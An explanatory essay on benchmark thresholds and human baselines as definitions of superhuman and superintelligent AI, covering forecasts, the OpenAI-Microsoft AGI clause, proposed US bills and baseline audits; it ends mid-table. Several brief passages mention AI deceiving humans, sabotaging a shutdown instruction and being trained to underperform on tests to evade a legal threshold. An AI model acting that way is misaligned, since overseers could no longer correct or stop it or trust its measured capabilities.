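# Benchmark Accuracy Thresholds as Definitions of Superhuman and Superintelligent AI

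## What the words mean and what a threshold claims

Researchers compare AI systems mostly by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. When a system scores higher than people did on the same tasks, its makers or the press often call it "superhuman", and they sometimes call a system that gets nearly everything right "superintelligent". These words now appear in forecasts, contracts and laws as well as headlines, so it matters whether a score can determine when they apply.

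In an invented example, a mushroom society collects 100 photographs and puts four species names under each. Two members write down the right name for every photograph, and their list is the answer key. A system's accuracy is the share of its 100 answers that match the key. The society then gives the test to 20 members, with ten minutes and no field guide, and they average 72%. That average is a human baseline, which is the score of a particular group of people under particular conditions. If the society had tested 20 passers-by instead, the baseline might have been 30%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

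Some years later, five AI systems all score between 96% and 98%. Suppose three names in the answer key are wrong. A system that knew every mushroom perfectly would score 97%, and a system at 98% must have matched at least one of the errors. People can no longer tell from the small differences between the five which is best, a state researchers call saturation.

### Superintelligence, AGI and superhuman skill

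None of the standard definitions of superintelligence mentions a test score. The mathematician I. J. Good's essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965) defines an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument depends on the word "all". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every such activity can design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. A machine that surpassed everyone at a hundred other activities but was poor at designing machines would give no reason to expect one.

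*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills and general wisdom among these fields, along with creativity in science. General wisdom would be hard to score against an answer key. The paper excludes companies and the scientific community, although they can do things no single person can, because they are not intellects and they do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes a looser, tentative definition from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

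The comparison group differs between these texts, from any man however clever, to the best brains, to "humans". A recent definition from Google DeepMind uses a much more capable group. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Its example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The system must reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition fixes the technology at 2010 because human performance improves as tools do.

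Genewein and colleagues draw on a numerical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. The score is theoretical and cannot be administered as a test, and they say they do not use it literally. Other writers have proposed definitions with numbers that could in principle be measured, such as the required lead over teams of experts in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025).

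Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects companies' own definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Google DeepMind refers to AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Fletcher and Khan point out that "humans" here could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average, or all of humanity together.

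"Superhuman", by contrast, usually describes performance at one task and implies nothing about others. Bostrom (2014) labels programs for checkers, Othello and Scrabble superhuman in a table of game-playing programs in *Superintelligence*. Genewein and colleagues consider AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, superhuman but not superintelligent, because each is superhuman in only a single domain. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since current models already are. The three terms therefore don't describe successive stages, since a system can be superhuman at something decades before any system is generally intelligent.

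### What "superhuman" leaves open

Authors disagree about whom a superhuman system has to beat. In Bostrom's table, a crossword program that finished in the top quarter of a human tournament is rated only "expert level". The bar is often lower in research on language models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes "superhuman" performance in that field as beating average human accuracy on the questions, a standard the crossword program would easily meet.

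The gap between the two usages can be very wide. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?*, a newsletter article written when GPT-4 was among the leading models, uses the word to mean better than most humans, or even most experts. It reports that on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, non-specialists score 35% and experts score about 90% in their own fields. A model that scores 60% is far above the non-specialists and far below the experts. Even "typical human" is hard to define. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013 about machines that do most jobs as well as a typical human, one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is.

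A study of radiologists shows the problem. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) compared a neural network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays with four practising radiologists on 420 images. It used the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged images that the answer key labels as pneumonia and the share of images labelled as pneumonia that are flagged. The network scored 0.435. The radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, an average of 0.387. The network beat the radiologists' average and three of the four radiologists, and lost narrowly to the best. It presumably also beat almost everyone who is not a radiologist. Had the study recruited only the other three radiologists, it could have reported that the network beat every radiologist tested.

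The version of the task matters as much as the choice of people. In the CheXNet study, both the program and the radiologists saw only the front view, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view, and neither had the patient's history. A different selection of images can also give a very different result. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) used 50 difficult cases from several kinds of scan. Board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly and trainees 45%, while GPT-5, the best of five general-purpose AI models, diagnosed 30%. The two results do not contradict each other, because RadLE tested different systems from CheXNet, and much stronger models have come out since. But a claim that AI is "better than radiologists at reading scans" needs to specify which scans.

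Whether a score counts as superhuman can also depend on cost. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, while paid online workers average roughly 64% on a similar set. o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, at around $3,000 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. Its score can be called superhuman if the number of attempts and the expense are ignored. That judgment may change quickly, because the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen between five-fold and thirteen-fold a year since 2023, according to estimates cited by Genewein and colleagues.

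### The two rules and the inference behind them

People generally use one of two rules to turn a score into one of these labels. Under the baseline threshold, a system is superhuman once it scores above the human baseline. Under the near-perfect threshold, a system is superhuman or superintelligent once its accuracy passes a fixed high mark, such as 95% or 99%, regardless of how people score.

A system can satisfy either rule without satisfying the other. A system that scores 75% on the mushroom test passes the baseline threshold but is far from perfect. On a test of simple sums where careful adults score 99.5%, a system that scores 99% is nearly perfect but fails the baseline threshold.

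*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) provides a current example of the baseline threshold. Its chart of human and AI scores lists graduate-level science questions and the diagnosis of published medical cases under the heading "AI crossed the expert baseline". For two other benchmarks, one of office tasks and one of household tasks for robots, the chart sets the human baseline at 100% because people routinely do such tasks. No system can score above 100%, so AI could at most match the human baseline on those two benchmarks.

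CheXNet shows that the two rules can give different results. It passed the baseline threshold against the average radiologist with an F1 score of only 0.435 out of a possible 1. *Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays Derived from a U-Net Segmentation Model* (2026) attributes the low scores of both CheXNet and the radiologists to how ambiguous pneumonia looks on an X-ray. F1 differs greatly from accuracy here because only about 60 of the 420 images showed pneumonia. A program that always answered "no pneumonia" would have been about 86% accurate without detecting any cases, so a high score is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial strategy would score.

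To get from a benchmark score to a claim about superhuman or superintelligent AI, either rule relies on an inference with four steps:

1. The people tested stand for "humans".
2. The score reliably shows a lead over them.
3. The test stands for an ability.
4. That ability stands for intelligence in general.

Each step can hold or fail on its own. Calling a system superhuman at a named ability requires only the first three steps, and calling it superintelligent also requires the fourth.

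Whether the people tested represent humans in general depends on who they were, and small groups vary a great deal. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three human readers answered the same 80 questions about chest X-rays and got 81%, 59% and 74%. The AI model Gemma-4-26B got 69% on the 71 questions counted for it. If the study had tested only one reader, the model would have counted as superhuman only against the one who got 59%. The near-perfect threshold doesn't require anyone to sit the test, but calling a system superhuman for reaching it assumes that people would score lower.

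Even a lead over the right people can be too uncertain to count. Rajpurkar and colleagues resampled their 420 images 10,000 times and found that the 95% interval for CheXNet's advantage over the average radiologist was entirely above zero. This method accounts for chance in the choice of images but not in the choice of radiologists. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) reanalysed the comparison with the variation among readers included. It used AUC, a measure of how well a reader separates sick from healthy patients, on which guessing scores 0.5. CheXNet scored 0.77 and the radiologists 0.73, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.83, and the paper called the evidence for a meaningful difference "not compelling". CheXNet may still have been the better reader, but four radiologists were too few to show it.

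How well a test measures the ability it is named after is a separate question, which psychologists call construct validity. Kearns observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so that a good score on mathematics problems becomes "mathematical reasoning". But a model may score well because it saw the questions during training, or the answer key may contain errors. Several studies have also found that rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can change results drastically. In the chest X-ray study just mentioned, the model could answer without the image, so its score does not show that it can read X-rays. CheXNet's developers had no independent record of who was ill, so they scored each reader, human or machine, against the labels of the other four. The score therefore measures agreement among readers, which is related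 to detecting pneumonia but is not the same thing.

The inference from one ability to general intelligence has the worst record. Bostrom notes that a special-purpose algorithm was enough to play grandmaster chess, which people once thought would require a high degree of general intelligence. Fletcher and Khan treat benchmark performance as probably necessary but not sufficient for a claim of AGI, since benchmarks mostly pose well-specified problems and much of human competence lies in handling badly specified ones. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects any checklist of fixed skills, with or without human baselines. It argues that the number of possible skills is unlimited, so evaluators should measure how quickly a system adapts to a new task.

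Checkers is about as clear a case of superhuman performance as there is. Jonathan Schaeffer and his team solved the game, meaning that their program always makes the best possible move. The result doesn't depend on which humans it plays, there is no statistical doubt about it, and playing checkers is both the test and the ability being tested. Even so, the program's play is not evidence of intelligence beyond checkers.

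## The case for a fixed threshold, and its use in forecasts, contracts and laws

A threshold can be worth having even if it is a poor definition, because people often need to agree on when a word applies before they know how things will turn out. Suppose the mushroom society announces in January that it will call a system superhuman once it scores above 95% on the 100 photographs. Anyone with the photographs and the answer key can then check a claim, so a company can't call its identification app superhuman at 88%. If the app later scores 97% and a member who dislikes it objects that real expertise lies in smell and texture, the other members can ask why that member didn't say so in January. The society can also record the date when a system passes.

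The case for a fixed threshold depends on setting it before anyone knows the result. Supporters and sceptics then have to defend a mark without knowing whom it will favour, whereas afterwards each side can pick the definition that suits it. Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial before it begins for much the same reason. This argument applies to any criterion fixed in advance, including a chess match or a list of jobs, so it doesn't favour accuracy over other criteria. Accuracy is attractive mainly because it is easy to measure and leaves little to argue about. By contrast, two people could apply Bostrom's phrase "practically every field" to the same system for years without agreeing.

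A threshold fixed in advance can still be the wrong one. If the society discovers in June that its photographs were online all along with the names attached, it must either honour a result it no longer believes or change the rule after the fact. Much of the dispute over "moving goalposts" in AI is about this choice.

### Moving goalposts

Supporters of AI have long complained that critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Deni Ellis Béchard traces this history in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that a machine passes a test of intelligence if a judge who exchanges text with it and with a person can't reliably tell which is which. Chess served as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it mattered much less in discussions of intelligence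 afterward. A vision model surpassed estimated human performance at classifying objects in 2015, and AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go players by 2017. GPT-4.5 decisively passed a Turing test in 2025, but the result received little news coverage. Béchard cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that once a machine can do a task, people dismiss the task as merely mechanical to preserve what is distinctive about humanity.

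Some of what looks like moving the goalposts was a reasonable response to evidence. People chose chess as a test because they thought it required general intelligence, but Deep Blue showed that a machine could play it well and do nothing else. It then made sense to stop treating chess as a measure of intelligence, just as a doctor would stop using a blood test that comes out positive in healthy people.

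It is often possible to tell whether a critic dropped a test because it was flawed or because a machine passed it. A critic who found a flaw should be able to describe it without mentioning the machine's score, and to name a better test that the machine might pass. By this standard, the decision to stop using chess as a test looks fair. Critics objected that the program could do only one thing, which was true, and they correctly predicted that it would be useless elsewhere. The same objection is much weaker against a language model that does well on a simulated bar exam, builds websites and translates speech. Someone who said in 1997 that one machine with many unrelated skills would impress them, and who is not impressed now, should explain what changed their mind.

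A company that wants to announce AGI can lower the standard by looking at what its model does and then choosing the easiest of several definitions. A threshold set in advance would prevent this as well.

### Why chess is the clearest case

People disagreed about what Deep Blue's 1997 victory meant for intelligence, but hardly anyone now disputes that computers are superhuman at chess. The match alone was weak evidence of this, because Deep Blue won by only 3½ points to 2½. In 2005 a computer called Hydra beat Michael Adams, then one of the ten best players in the world, by 5½ to ½, and programs have improved greatly since.

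The agreement is possible partly because chess needs no answer key. The rules determine who won a game without anyone having to know the best move, so a program can win more games by playing moves that no grandmaster understands. An answer key contains only what the people who wrote it knew, so a system loses a point when it is right and the mushroom society is wrong.

Results between players feed into a rating scale named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating *a* and player B has rating *b*, A's expected share of the points in a game between them is

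1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

Under the Elo system, a player has an expected score of 50% against an opponent with an equal rating, about 91% with a lead of 400 points, and about 99% with a lead of 800. The scale has no top, but measuring a very strong player requires opponents who can sometimes win or draw against it. Humans can no longer do this against the best programs, so the programs play one another. A written test can't be extended this way, so people must write harder questions once every system gets nearly everything right.

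Few other abilities can be measured like chess, where one player beats the other. When two radiologists read the same scan, or two writers answer the same essay question, someone has to judge whose work is better. This brings back the original problem of a human standard that the machine may exceed.

### Measuring a machine by the rarity of its human equals

Mathematics is a partial exception, since people or software can check a proof that nobody could have written into an answer key. It also has competitions with published results. One recent proposal uses these to replace a single threshold with a scale. It asks how rare a person as good as the machine would be, and converts the answer to the IQ scale, on which scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If a fraction *p* of people are at least as good as the machine, its score is

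100 + 15 × *z*

where *z* is the number of standard deviations above the mean that only a fraction *p* of people exceed. About 1 person in 6 is above 115, 1 in 40 above 130 and 1 in 750 above 145.

The ladder below applies this to the United States, where about 4.1 million people are born each year. The AIME is an invitational exam for high-school students, and the IMO is the International Mathematical Olympiad.

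| Achievement | Americans per year | Rarity | "Maths IQ" | First AI system to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
| Place on the US IMO team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) |
| IMO gold medal | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
| Perfect IMO score | about 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu (2026) |

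This is more informative than the word "superhuman" because it gives an estimate of how many people the machine has yet to beat. On these figures, perhaps 40 or 50 Americans perform at about the same level as the 2026 systems.

Several of the assumptions look weak, however. The United States sends six students to the IMO because the rules allow six. If the rules allowed twelve, team members would be half as rare without any change in ability. The AIME figure is the number of qualifiers from several school years divided by the births of one year, which works only if nobody qualifies twice. If the same students qualified four years running, only 1,750 of them would come from each birth year, so the rarity would be about 1 in 2,300 and the score 150 instead of 144.

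The calculation also treats everyone who never entered a competition as less able than those who did. Suppose that for each team member there are nine equally talented students who preferred music or had no coach. The rarity is then 1 in 68,000, and the score falls from 170 to 163. A tenfold error in rarity changes the score by only seven points, so small differences in score can hide very large differences in rarity.

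An AI system can match a person's result without working under the same conditions. AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. A stricter set of thresholds would require AI systems to work under the same conditions as people.

The scale also can't score a system that is superhuman in the strictest sense, meaning better than everyone. With eight billion people alive, the rarest possible human is 1 in eight billion, which corresponds to a score of about 195. A companion proposal for such systems is that the AI should set an exam that experts can't answer even with all their tools, but whose answers they can easily verify. The proposal needs a further rule that the AI must be able to solve its own exam without having seen the key. Otherwise the test is too easy, because anyone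 with a computer can multiply two enormous prime numbers and ask experts to recover them from the product.

The biggest difficulty is the term "IQ". People who are good at one intellectual task tend to be good at others, so we can infer something about an IMO medallist's general ability from how rare medallists are. This need not be true of a machine. A pocket calculator multiplies twelve-digit numbers faster than any human can, so a scale based on arithmetic would rank it above every human.

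### Smith's argument that superintelligence is already here

In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economist Noah Smith argues that AI is already superintelligent and that a calculator's abilities should count for more than they usually do. A hundred years ago, he says, people would have counted fast calculation and good memory as part of intelligence. Once computers became vastly better at both, people reserved the word for what machines still couldn't do, such as using language and recognising complex patterns. Smith argues that language models now do those things at roughly human level and also have a computer's speed and memory, so they can do mental work that no person can. In his view, they can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, hold expert knowledge of every subject at once and work without rest.

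Smith accepts that AI is worse than people at some tasks, but replies that human abilities are uneven too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, and his rabbit distinguishes sounds far better than he can, yet nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence.

His point about benchmarks is a serious challenge to measuring superintelligence by test scores. Benchmarks such as ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, focus on what computers couldn't do in 2021 and leave out most of what machines already did better than people. A system that is only human-level on such tests could still be far ahead overall. Adding a million simple arithmetic problems to a test would create the opposite bias, and there is no agreed way to weight the tasks.

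Whether Smith is right depends mostly on the definition. The AI he describes does not meet Bostrom's, which requires superiority in practically every field, including wisdom and social skills. Smith suspects that AI may never be much better than thoughtful people at judgement and taste. His own definition requires only that some abilities be far beyond human and the rest good enough, but he sets no threshold for "good enough", so it is hard to say in which year the claim became true. He also thinks that AI would need permanent autonomy, long-term memory, capable robots and control of its own production chain before it could take over the planet. So when people use "superintelligence" to warn of a takeover, they mean something that, by his own account, has not arrived.

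### The Metaculus questions

The disagreement with Smith has no direct consequences, but other thresholds are used to settle forecasts, have financial consequences or could lead to prison sentences. On the forecasting website Metaculus, users estimate when an event will happen, and each question needs written criteria for deciding when it has. Two long-running questions ask when AI will become general. *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces criteria for the stronger one, and *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* compares the two sets. Each set has four requirements, and a single unified system must meet all of them.

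| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and language | At least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun | At least 75% on every subject of MMLU and 90% on average |
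| Exams and code | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first attempt |
| Games and robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |
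| Who should be able to do it | A typical college-educated person | At least some people |

The scores are the most precise part, but they also have problems. Because the MMLU requirement applies to every subject, a system that knew a subject perfectly would still fail if more than a quarter of the answers in that subject's key were wrong. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is a sensible guard against memorised answers, but companies train models on so much of the web that few could promise to have met it, and outsiders can't check.

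Other criteria depend on judgement or on institutions that may not last. The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, has not taken place since 2019. Metaculus administrators decide whether a two-hour Turing test was well designed. GPT-4.5's success in 2025 doesn't meet this stronger requirement, since its test used text conversations of about five minutes. Critics have pointed out that a judge can expose many chatbots by asking for something their makers forbid, in which case the machine fails because of company policy rather than a lack of ability.

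Because one system must meet every requirement, the date depends on whichever requirement is met last. For the stronger question, the two benchmark scores are probably the easiest requirements for current systems, and the model car may be the hardest. A Metaculus forecast of "AGI" could therefore in practice be a forecast of robotic dexterity. A system that automated all office work but couldn't assemble the model car would change the economy without resolving the question.

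A system might also meet the criteria without being general enough to count as AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, from a site where people bet with play money, raises this possibility for the stronger Metaculus criteria. Its author worries about a rigid model that can't develop new capabilities for itself. A handful of traders put the chance at 76%, which shows that the doubt exists but is weak evidence of anything else. When the Manifold question was written, Metaculus forecasts for the stronger question ranged from 2026 to 2047, and Smith also noted that forecasters there still placed AGI in the future. Some readers argue instead that a machine that did everything on the stronger list would be a weak superintelligence, well past AGI.

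These defects are tolerable on a forecasting site, which needs a question that can be resolved more than it needs a perfect concept. Users who read the criteria know what to predict. The resulting date becomes misleading when people quote it as a forecast of "AGI" without mentioning criteria such as the model-car task.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, the companies agreed that Microsoft's licence would cover only technology from before OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when a system met that definition. The criterion was a description rather than a measurable threshold, and OpenAI stood to gain from deciding that it had been met.

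In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems were capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. This criterion is harder to declare met at will than "most economically valuable work", because accountants can check a profit. But profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as ability. A company could make $100 billion from advertisements shown beside a mediocre chatbot, while a system that did every job better than people might make very little if rivals sold the same thing.

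The companies revised their agreement again on October 28, 2025. According to Scientific American, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but the announced terms specified no test, which left the definition to the panel. Béchard asks how its members would decide. Definitions in the field differ so much that two equally good panels might well disagree.

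The same revision gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models developed after AGI. That may have mattered more than the panel, because it made the vague term "AGI" less consequential and so gave the companies less reason to fight over its meaning.

A benchmark score would have cost less to obtain than a panel's judgment and would have measured capability more directly than profit. It would also have given OpenAI, which had a financial interest in reaching the threshold, a reason to train its models for the benchmark.

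### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to make superintelligence illegal. The bill relies on a description of superintelligence, and its sponsors changed their public account of that description within three weeks. In their summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Most authors call a system that only matches people AGI. By 23 September, the sponsors defined superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

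Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026), published the day after the first summary appeared, objects that the definition could cover the software of ordinary computers and phones. This overlooks the phrase "a broad range", since a phone is better than people at arithmetic and a few other things but can't match them broadly by itself. A more serious problem is that neither version specifies which humans or which domains to use in the comparison. Leading models may already qualify if they are compared with the median person, mostly in school and university subjects, but they don't if they are compared with the best expert in every field.

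The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

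In the Reason article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that existing systems already have these traits by the sponsors' own account. Their press release said today's models can automate research towards smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are on the list. Schlangen also cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research is debatable, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

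Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that it wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. These readings are compatible with Schlangen's broader one, because a ban could spare ordinary chatbots and still reach the leading models. Judging by the press release, his objection seems right about the leading models. The sponsors might not see this as a defect, since they want to halt the most advanced development anyway. But it means that the bill's practical effect depends more on the list of precursors than on the definition of superintelligence in its title.

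Vagueness matters more in this bill than on Metaculus because a developer needs to know before training a system whether it will be legal. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison, and Schlangen notes that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The bill was still in committee in November 2026.

### Why laws count computing power instead of test scores

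None of these legal tests uses a benchmark score. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the same bill's temporary pause on advanced AI would use a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training computation. A rival proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, does not define intelligence. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would apply to systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from those systems. The government could order a shutdown after unintended AI conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or after certain misbehaviour, such as sabotaging a shutdown instruction.

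Lawmakers have good reasons to prefer quantities such as training computation to test scores. An inspector can estimate the computation for a training run before it starts, but can't test a system until it has been built. It is also easier to fake a low score than a high one, and a ban would encourage low scores. OpenAI had a reason to score high under its contract with Microsoft, but a company that would lose its product at 95% has a reason to score 94%. It could leave relevant material out of the training data or train the model to get some questions wrong.

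*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that shows both the appeal and the weakness of counting computation. It describes superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but its limits apply to the computation used in training. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are deliberately low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, trained with roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would be over the treaty's limit but under the 10²⁵ that Landes reports for the American bill.

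Computation is only an indirect measure of ability. As algorithms and data improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable system, so a fixed limit on computation permits stronger AI each year. The ability needed to reach a given score on a fixed benchmark doesn't change in this way. Scher and colleagues address the problem with computation limits by letting the parties change them later and by restricting research into better algorithms.

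## Better than which humans? How human baselines are made

To apply the baseline threshold, researchers first have to test people. They must decide whom to recruit, how to train and pay them, how much time and which tools to allow, which questions to ask, and how to combine the answers into one score. Any of these choices can shift the baseline by more than a system's lead over it.

### Who takes the test, and with what

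Researchers often recruit whoever is easy to reach. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task AI models can complete without written reasoning, recruited participants through the researchers' professional networks. They solved 67.5% of the problems they attempted. The data contain 31 participation records, but it isn't clear how many people these represent. The records come from two sources with no shared identifiers, so the researchers didn't try to count individuals.

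*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticises the use of graduate students, collaborators and online workers as stand-ins for "humans". These groups come mostly from rich Western countries and have more schooling than most of the world. If they score 70%, that depends on both their education and the difficulty of the questions, and a reader can't separate the two from the score alone. Some studies recruit more widely. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), for example, tested 486 members of the general public.

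A baseline can also come from people who are far more skilled than is typical. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares models with the five fastest people to solve each problem on Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. A model that is slower than these five may still be faster than nearly everyone else who solved the problem. According to the study, some of the five may also have had help from AI, since the problems appeared between May 2025 and April 2026, when AI tools were widely available.

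Other researchers openly allow AI help. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the task is to build an AI agent for a simulated business user. Two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours, and they could use a coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The AI they were compared with also used Opus 4.8, and it did worse than the stronger of the two people on most tasks. This suggests that a skilled person can still add something to the model, but it doesn't show how well the person would have done alone. For an employer whose programmers all use AI, this comparison may be more useful than one with unaided people.

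A human baseline depends as much on the time people are given as on the tools they can use. The mushroom society's members averaged 72% at six seconds a photograph, but they might have scored 90% with an afternoon and a field guide. The right score to compare an app against depends on what the app replaces. It is 72% if the app replaces a quick glance, and 90% if it replaces a careful look with a book in hand.

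### One group, three thresholds

Even after people have taken a test, their answers don't determine a single baseline. Suppose that five people each answer 70% of the questions correctly, and that they succeed and fail independently of one another. Their average is 70%. If they vote, and an answer needs at least three of the five votes, the group is right whenever three, four or five of them are right. The probability of that is

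10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The testers could also give the group credit whenever at least one member is right. All five are wrong with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so the group would score about 99.8%. A system that scores 80% is superhuman compared with the average, but it scores below the vote and far below the group that needs only one right answer.

| Each person's accuracy | Average | At least three of five right | At least one of five right |
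|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 92% |

Voting helps only when people are right more often than not. On questions where each person is right 40% of the time, a vote lowers the score to 32%. The "at least one" column also counts lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, five people tossing coins would reach 97%, although they couldn't say which of their answers to submit. The measure makes more sense for tasks where a correct solution is easy to recognise once somebody finds it, as with many mathematical proofs.

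People tend to find the same questions hard, so their errors are not independent. If all five members of the mushroom society know the same 70 species and none of the other 30, all three methods give 70%. The gap between the methods therefore depends on how much people's knowledge differs, which an average alone doesn't show.

In practice, people's average score can be far below the share of tasks that at least one person solves. *H-ARC* (2024) found that online workers averaged roughly 64% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the visual puzzles that o3 attempted, while 98.8% of the same puzzles were solved by at least one worker. o3's 87.5% on a similar set falls between the two. The workers' average also allows three attempts at each puzzle, and with one attempt it was only 47.8%. Some workers dropped out, and depending on how well they would have done, the three-attempt average could be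 anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%.

### The audit of SuperGLUE and SQuAD

Before chatbots became widespread, many claims of superhuman language understanding rested on the benchmarks SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores came from. By then, the best systems beat the human baseline on six SuperGLUE tasks, and by 8.3 and 4.1 percentage points on two versions of SQuAD.

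The baselines turned out to have little in common with one another:

| Task | Preparation and pay | Questions for the people | Route to a single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | Training round, then $23.75 an hour | 100, about 3% of the test | Majority vote of five |
| RTE: whether one sentence follows from another | 20 practice examples, then $17 an hour | 500 of 3,000 | Majority vote of five |
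| WiC: whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | No list of senses to consult | 300 of 1,400 | Average of individual scores |
| MultiRC: questions that need several sentences of a passage | Unknown pay | All 166 | Majority vote of four |
| SQuAD 1.1: finding the answer in a passage | $9 an hour, about 24 seconds a question | The development and test sets | One person's answer against other people's |

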